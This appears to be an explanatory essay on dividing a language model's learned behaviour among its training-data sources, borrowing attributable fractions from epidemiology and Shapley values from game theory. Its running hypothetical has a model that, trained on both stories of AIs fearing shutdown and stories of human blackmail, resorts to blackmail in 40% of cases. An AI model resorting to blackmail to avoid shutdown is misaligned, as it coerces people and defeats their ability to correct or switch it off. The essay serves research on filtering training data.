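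*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar result for post-training data. The researchers post-trained a 32-billion-parameter model with one kind of example left out, and then on each kind alone. They measured introspection as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. The model scored 14.4 points with all the data and 8.3 with code examples alone, yet leaving code out of the full set lowered the score only to 14.2. The researchers conclude that no single kind of data was necessary or sufficient. No kind does look necessary, but multilingual data seems to have been sufficient, since the model scored 14.9 when trained on it alone.

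*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) works out the extreme case, in which training examples fall into groups and the model can learn everything a group has to offer from any one of its examples. If every group has at least two examples, removing any single one changes nothing, so each has a share of zero, even though the model would learn nothing if all of them were removed.

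### Sources that work together

Suppose one source describes AIs that fear being shut down and another describes how people blackmail their colleagues. Training on either alone has little effect, but a model trained on both often resorts to blackmail.

| Text in the corpus | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neither source | 10% |
| Shutdown stories only | 12% |
| Blackmail stories only | 12% |
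| Both sources | 40% |

Removing either source alone lowers the rate from 40% to 12%, so each has a share of 28/40, or 70%. Removing both lowers it to 10%, for a joint share of 75%. The separate shares add up to 140% because they overlap. Of the 30 percentage points that the two sources add together, each adds 2 by itself and the other 26 appear only when both are present. Removing either source eliminates those 26 points, so they count towards both shares.

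According to Levine, the shares of a disease attributed to single causes usually add up to more than 100% for the same reason. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes that epidemiologists still debate whether such totals are acceptable. The total itself is not wrong, but it is a mistake to read the shares as non-overlapping parts of a whole.

Pretraining sources probably interact in practice. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, compared 52 open models whose developers had published the mix of training data. They fitted a formula that predicts test performance from a model's size, the amount of training text and the proportions of eight kinds of text. Code appeared to help more when the corpus also contained scientific or mathematical text, while mathematics and books appeared to interfere with each other.

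Hamidieh and colleagues say that these estimates are associations. The estimates also concern abilities rather than misbehaviour. The researchers trained small models on the mixtures that their formula rated best and worst for three tests, and the mixture rated best did better every time. But they chose those mixtures using the separate effect of each kind of text, so the experiment didn't test the interactions.

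### Guessing the joint share

Health researchers often know only the separate shares and have to estimate the joint one. If the risk factors occur independently and multiply each other's effects, the formula is

joint share = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₙ)

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the separate shares. For the two forums it gives 12%, when the true joint share is 69%. For the shutdown and blackmail stories it gives 91%, when the true figure is 75%.

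The assumption about interactions can matter more than any sampling error. A widely cited estimate attributed 40% of dementia to twelve modifiable risk factors, using a version of this formula that gives less weight to factors that tend to occur together. Welberry, Tisdell and colleagues (2023), in *Have We Been Underestimating Modifiable Dementia Risk?*, instead used records of which risk factors each person had, and assumed that the extra risks add up. They got 55.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55.2% to 56.1%. That narrow interval doesn't cover the possibility that the risks combine in some other way. A developer can avoid assuming how the effects of different sources combine by training at least one model without any of the suspected sources.

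### Cases a source helped to cause

The shares so far include only *excess* cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure. Greenland and Robins also define *aetiological* cases, to which the exposure contributed even if they would have occurred later without it.

Their example is a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 0.25. Two quite different stories fit these numbers:

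- The radiation gave six men leukaemia and had no effect on the other 18 cases. The aetiological fraction is also 0.25.
- The radiation brought every case forward by five years. Six men fell ill in the last five years of the period and would otherwise have stayed well until after it ended. The other 18 would still have fallen ill within the 20 years, but later. The radiation contributed to all 24 cases, so the aetiological fraction is 1.0.

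A larger study would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same totals. The choice between them depends on how radiation causes leukaemia. This choice also matters in court. Greenland and Robins discuss proposed laws that would compensate a victim only if the exposure had probably caused the disease. Under such a law, a court that relied on the excess fraction would reject every claim, even if the radiation had harmed all 24 men.

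Language models can have the same problem. Suppose that forum A appears in the first half of training and forum B in the second. A model trained on both learns the false claims from A, but a model trained without A learns them from B and ends up repeating them just as often. An ablation therefore gives A a share of zero, even though the actual model learned the claims from A. Ablations measure only the excess because they compare the behaviour of two models, and the second may behave the same way for a different reason.

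The excess can also shrink as training continues. Greenland and Robins use rabies as an extreme example. In the nineteenth century it killed practically everyone who developed it, but its victims would all have died within 120 years anyway, so the excess over that period is zero. Similarly, the longer a model trains, the more chances it has to learn the claims from other data. It therefore makes sense to test models at intermediate steps as well as at the end, as Nadkarni and colleagues recommend.

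A developer who has saved copies of both models throughout training can give every copy the same prompts to estimate how many cases forum A helped to cause. Suppose the finished model repeats the claims on 40 prompts, and the model trained without A does so on 36 of them. The excess fraction is 4/40, or 10%. If the second model started repeating the claims later in training than the first on 30 of those 36 prompts, A contributed to those 30 cases as well as the 4 excess ones. That makes 34 of the 40 cases, an aetiological fraction of 85%.

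That figure would be rough. Timing varies by chance from run to run, so the developer would again need unaltered reruns for comparison. The method also works badly when the forums are mixed together throughout training, because removing A might cause no delay even if half of the behaviour had come from A.

### Making the shares add up

Shares with a fixed total can be calculated by imagining that the sources are removed one after another. A source's *sequential attributable fraction* is the additional proportion of the original behaviour that disappears when that source is removed, after any earlier removals. If forum A is removed first, its share is 6%. Removing forum B next lowers the rate from 30% to 10%, so B's share is 20/32, or 62.5%. The two shares add up to the joint share of 69%, but reversing the order would swap them.

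*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* shows that the total is the same in any order, and gives two reasons why one removal affects the next. A better diet prevents some strokes, so a later treatment for blood pressure can't prevent those. A better diet also lowers blood pressure, which leaves less for the treatment to do. The second effect has a counterpart in a corpus, because filling the gap left by forum A with more of everything else adds text from forum B. Replacing either forum with the same outside text would avoid this.

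Sometimes the sources have a natural order. Mason and Tu (2008) divide the total along a chain of successive risk factors in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*. A developer who plans to filter one forum this year and another next year can likewise use that order. But often any order would be arbitrary, as Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016) point out in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*. The usual remedy is the *average attributable fraction*, which averages a source's sequential fractions over every possible order.

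| Share of the behaviour | Forums A and B | Shutdown and blackmail stories |
|---|---|---|
| Source removed first | 6.25% | 70% |
| Source removed second | 62.5% | 5% |
| Average for each source | 34.4% | 37.5% |
| Both sources together | 68.75% | 75% |

This average has the same form as the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. If *v*(S) is the rate of the behaviour in a model trained with the set of sources S, the value of source *i* among *n* sources is

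φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out source *i*, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The last bracket is the change when source *i* joins the set, and the factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before *i*. Dividing φᵢ by the actual rate gives the average share. The average over all orders is the same whether sources are added, as in Shapley's formula, or removed, as in the epidemiological one.

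When the causes hardly interact, averaging makes little difference. In simulated data based on an international study of stroke, Ferguson and O’Connell estimate separate shares of 11.3% for smoking and 26.9% for high blood pressure. These add up to 38.2%, only slightly more than the joint share of 37.5%. When they add diabetes as a third cause, the average shares are 10.1% for smoking, 26.4% for high blood pressure and 3.9% for diabetes.

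### Is the average fair?

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes ways to set prices for training data, lists the four conditions behind the Shapley value:

- The values add up to the total.
- Sources that make the same difference in every combination get equal values.
- A source that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- If a score is the sum of two others, a source's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

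No other division meets all four rules. The rules are reasonable for sharing a payment, but they don't describe how a model learned.

The average gives each source its own effect plus half of the interaction between the two. Of the 30 points that the shutdown and blackmail stories add, 26 need both. Each source gets its own 2 points plus half of the 26, which makes 15 points, or 37.5% of the 40% rate. Each forum adds 20 points on its own, but together they add 22, so the interaction is −18. Adding half of that to each forum's 20 points leaves 11, or 34.4% of the rate in that case. Price and MacNicoll (2015), in *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors*, show that the game-theory method always splits interactions equally, so the decision is which weights to use.

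They also discuss dividing the interaction between sources in proportion to the risk each adds separately. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when trained on neither of two sources, 30% with only the larger one, 14% with only the smaller one and 50% with both. The sources add 20 and 4 points separately, and their interaction adds another 16. Splitting the interaction equally attributes 56% of the behaviour to the larger source and 24% to the smaller one. A proportional split attributes 67% and 13%, and more training runs can't determine which split is right.

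Greenland and Robins reach a similar conclusion about workers whose lung cancer required both asbestos and smoking. They consider how to divide the compensation a legal problem rather than a scientific one. When they wrote, American courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay in full. Levine cites a harsher view from the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that we learn nothing about how several factors work, or what an intervention would do, by dividing causation among them. That seems right if the purpose is to understand or change a model, but someone who has to divide a bill still needs a rule.

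### Why the average doesn't predict a removal

Forum A's average share is 34%, but removing it eliminates only 6% of the behaviour if B stays and 62.5% if B has already been removed. Kargin (2003), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, suggests reporting how much a factor's contribution varies between orders. The standard deviation across orders is 28 percentage points for each forum and 32.5 for each of the sources that work together. Better measurements would not reduce this variation, because a source's effect depends on what else is in the corpus.

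In Kargin's medical example, four risk factors for heart attacks have a joint share of 77%. Abnormal levels of LDL cholesterol have an average share of about 41%, with a standard deviation of 12 points across orders. Smoking has an average share of 21%, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

Ranking sources by their average shares can therefore lead a developer to remove the wrong one. Suppose a third source adds 8 points to the rate whichever forums are in the corpus, raising it from 32% with both forums to 40%. The average shares are then 27.5% for each forum and 20% for the third source. But removing only one forum eliminates 5% of the behaviour, compared with 20% for removing only the third source.

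Machine-learning researchers have run into the same difficulty with *Data Shapley*, which applies the Shapley value to training data, usually to single examples. Many people use the scores to decide which examples to keep. In Bai and Zhi's model, redundant examples get some credit because the method divides each group's value equally among its members. But choosing the highest-scoring examples can still mean choosing many from the same group. In one test, ten examples chosen by Shapley value covered 6.0 of ten groups on average, while a method that reconsidered the remaining examples after each choice covered 9.7. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) reports that, without further assumptions about how performance depends on the data, selecting by Data Shapley can be no better than choosing at random.

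### Counting the runs

A developer needs a *full factorial ablation* to calculate every separate, sequential and average share. This means training a model on every combination of the sources, which takes 2ⁿ models for *n* sources: 4 for two sources, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. Tice and colleagues' models cost $35,000 each. At that price, testing five sources with one seed per combination would cost $1.1 million. Using proxies a tenth of the size would cost about $56,000 with five seeds per combination, but the sources might interact differently in them than in the full model.

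The number of orders grows much faster, to about 3.6 million for ten sources, but each order doesn't need its own model. Ferguson and O'Connell point out that every sequential fraction is the difference between two joint fractions, and ten sources have only 1,023 of those. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* reduces the number of models further by sampling 64 random orders, retraining a proxy model for each new combination of sources and reusing the result whenever that combination recurs. With ten sources, this would take at most 432 models.

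Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, need only one trained model per source. They study post-training on pairs of answers with the better one marked. If training on each source in turn reaches its ideal result, each source shifts the relative log-probabilities of any two answers by a fixed amount, whatever the model trained on before. They can then add up the shifts to work out how a model trained on any combination of sources would score the answers.

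This is not guaranteed for pretraining, and it fails for the two forums. If each forum shifted the log-odds of repeating a false claim by a fixed amount, the model trained on both would repeat the claims 62% of the time instead of 32%. Tamine and colleagues also stress that a source's value depends on the chosen measure of quality, so a source may rank high on one measure and low on another.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) estimates Shapley values for the examples in each batch during training, which avoids retraining and adds almost nothing to the running time. Like other influence scores, these values describe a single run, so they can't show whether a model trained without forum A would have learned the same claims from forum B.

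Random variation affects some of these measures more than others. Suppose there are two sources, one training run for each combination of them, and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between seeds. The interaction then has a standard error of 6 points, and the effect of removing one source from the full corpus has a standard error of 4.2 points. A source's average effect has a standard error of 3 points, because it averages two comparisons that together use all four models.

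Four of Tice and colleagues' models happen to form a factorial design. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs throughout training reduced the filter's effect by 8.8 points. This interaction has a standard error of six points, so it could be due to chance.

A developer who can't train a model on every combination of sources should train one on the full corpus, one without each source, and one without any of them. For five sources, that takes seven models instead of 32. If the separate shares add up to much less than the joint share, the sources are largely redundant. If they add up to much more, some of the sources reinforce each other's effects. The developer can then use the remaining compute to test the pairs most likely to interact.

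### Which share to use

A developer deciding whether to remove one source and keep the rest needs that source's separate share, because it measures the change users would see. The joint share is right for removing several sources at once. Sequential shares suit removal in stages, provided they are calculated in the planned order.

In the two examples, these shares lead to opposite decisions. Removing only one forum would eliminate almost none of the behaviour, so the developer should remove both or leave both alone. With the shutdown and blackmail stories, removing either source eliminates 70% of the behaviour and removing the other as well eliminates only another 5%, so the developer can remove one and keep whichever is more useful for other purposes.

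Average shares are for dividing money or blame, for example between two publishers who must share the cost of a harm. Anyone who reports them should state the weights, since splitting the interaction differently would change who pays. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular forum taught the model a false claim is asking about the aetiological fraction. The auditor can't determine this from any set of final rates and would need copies of the model saved during training.
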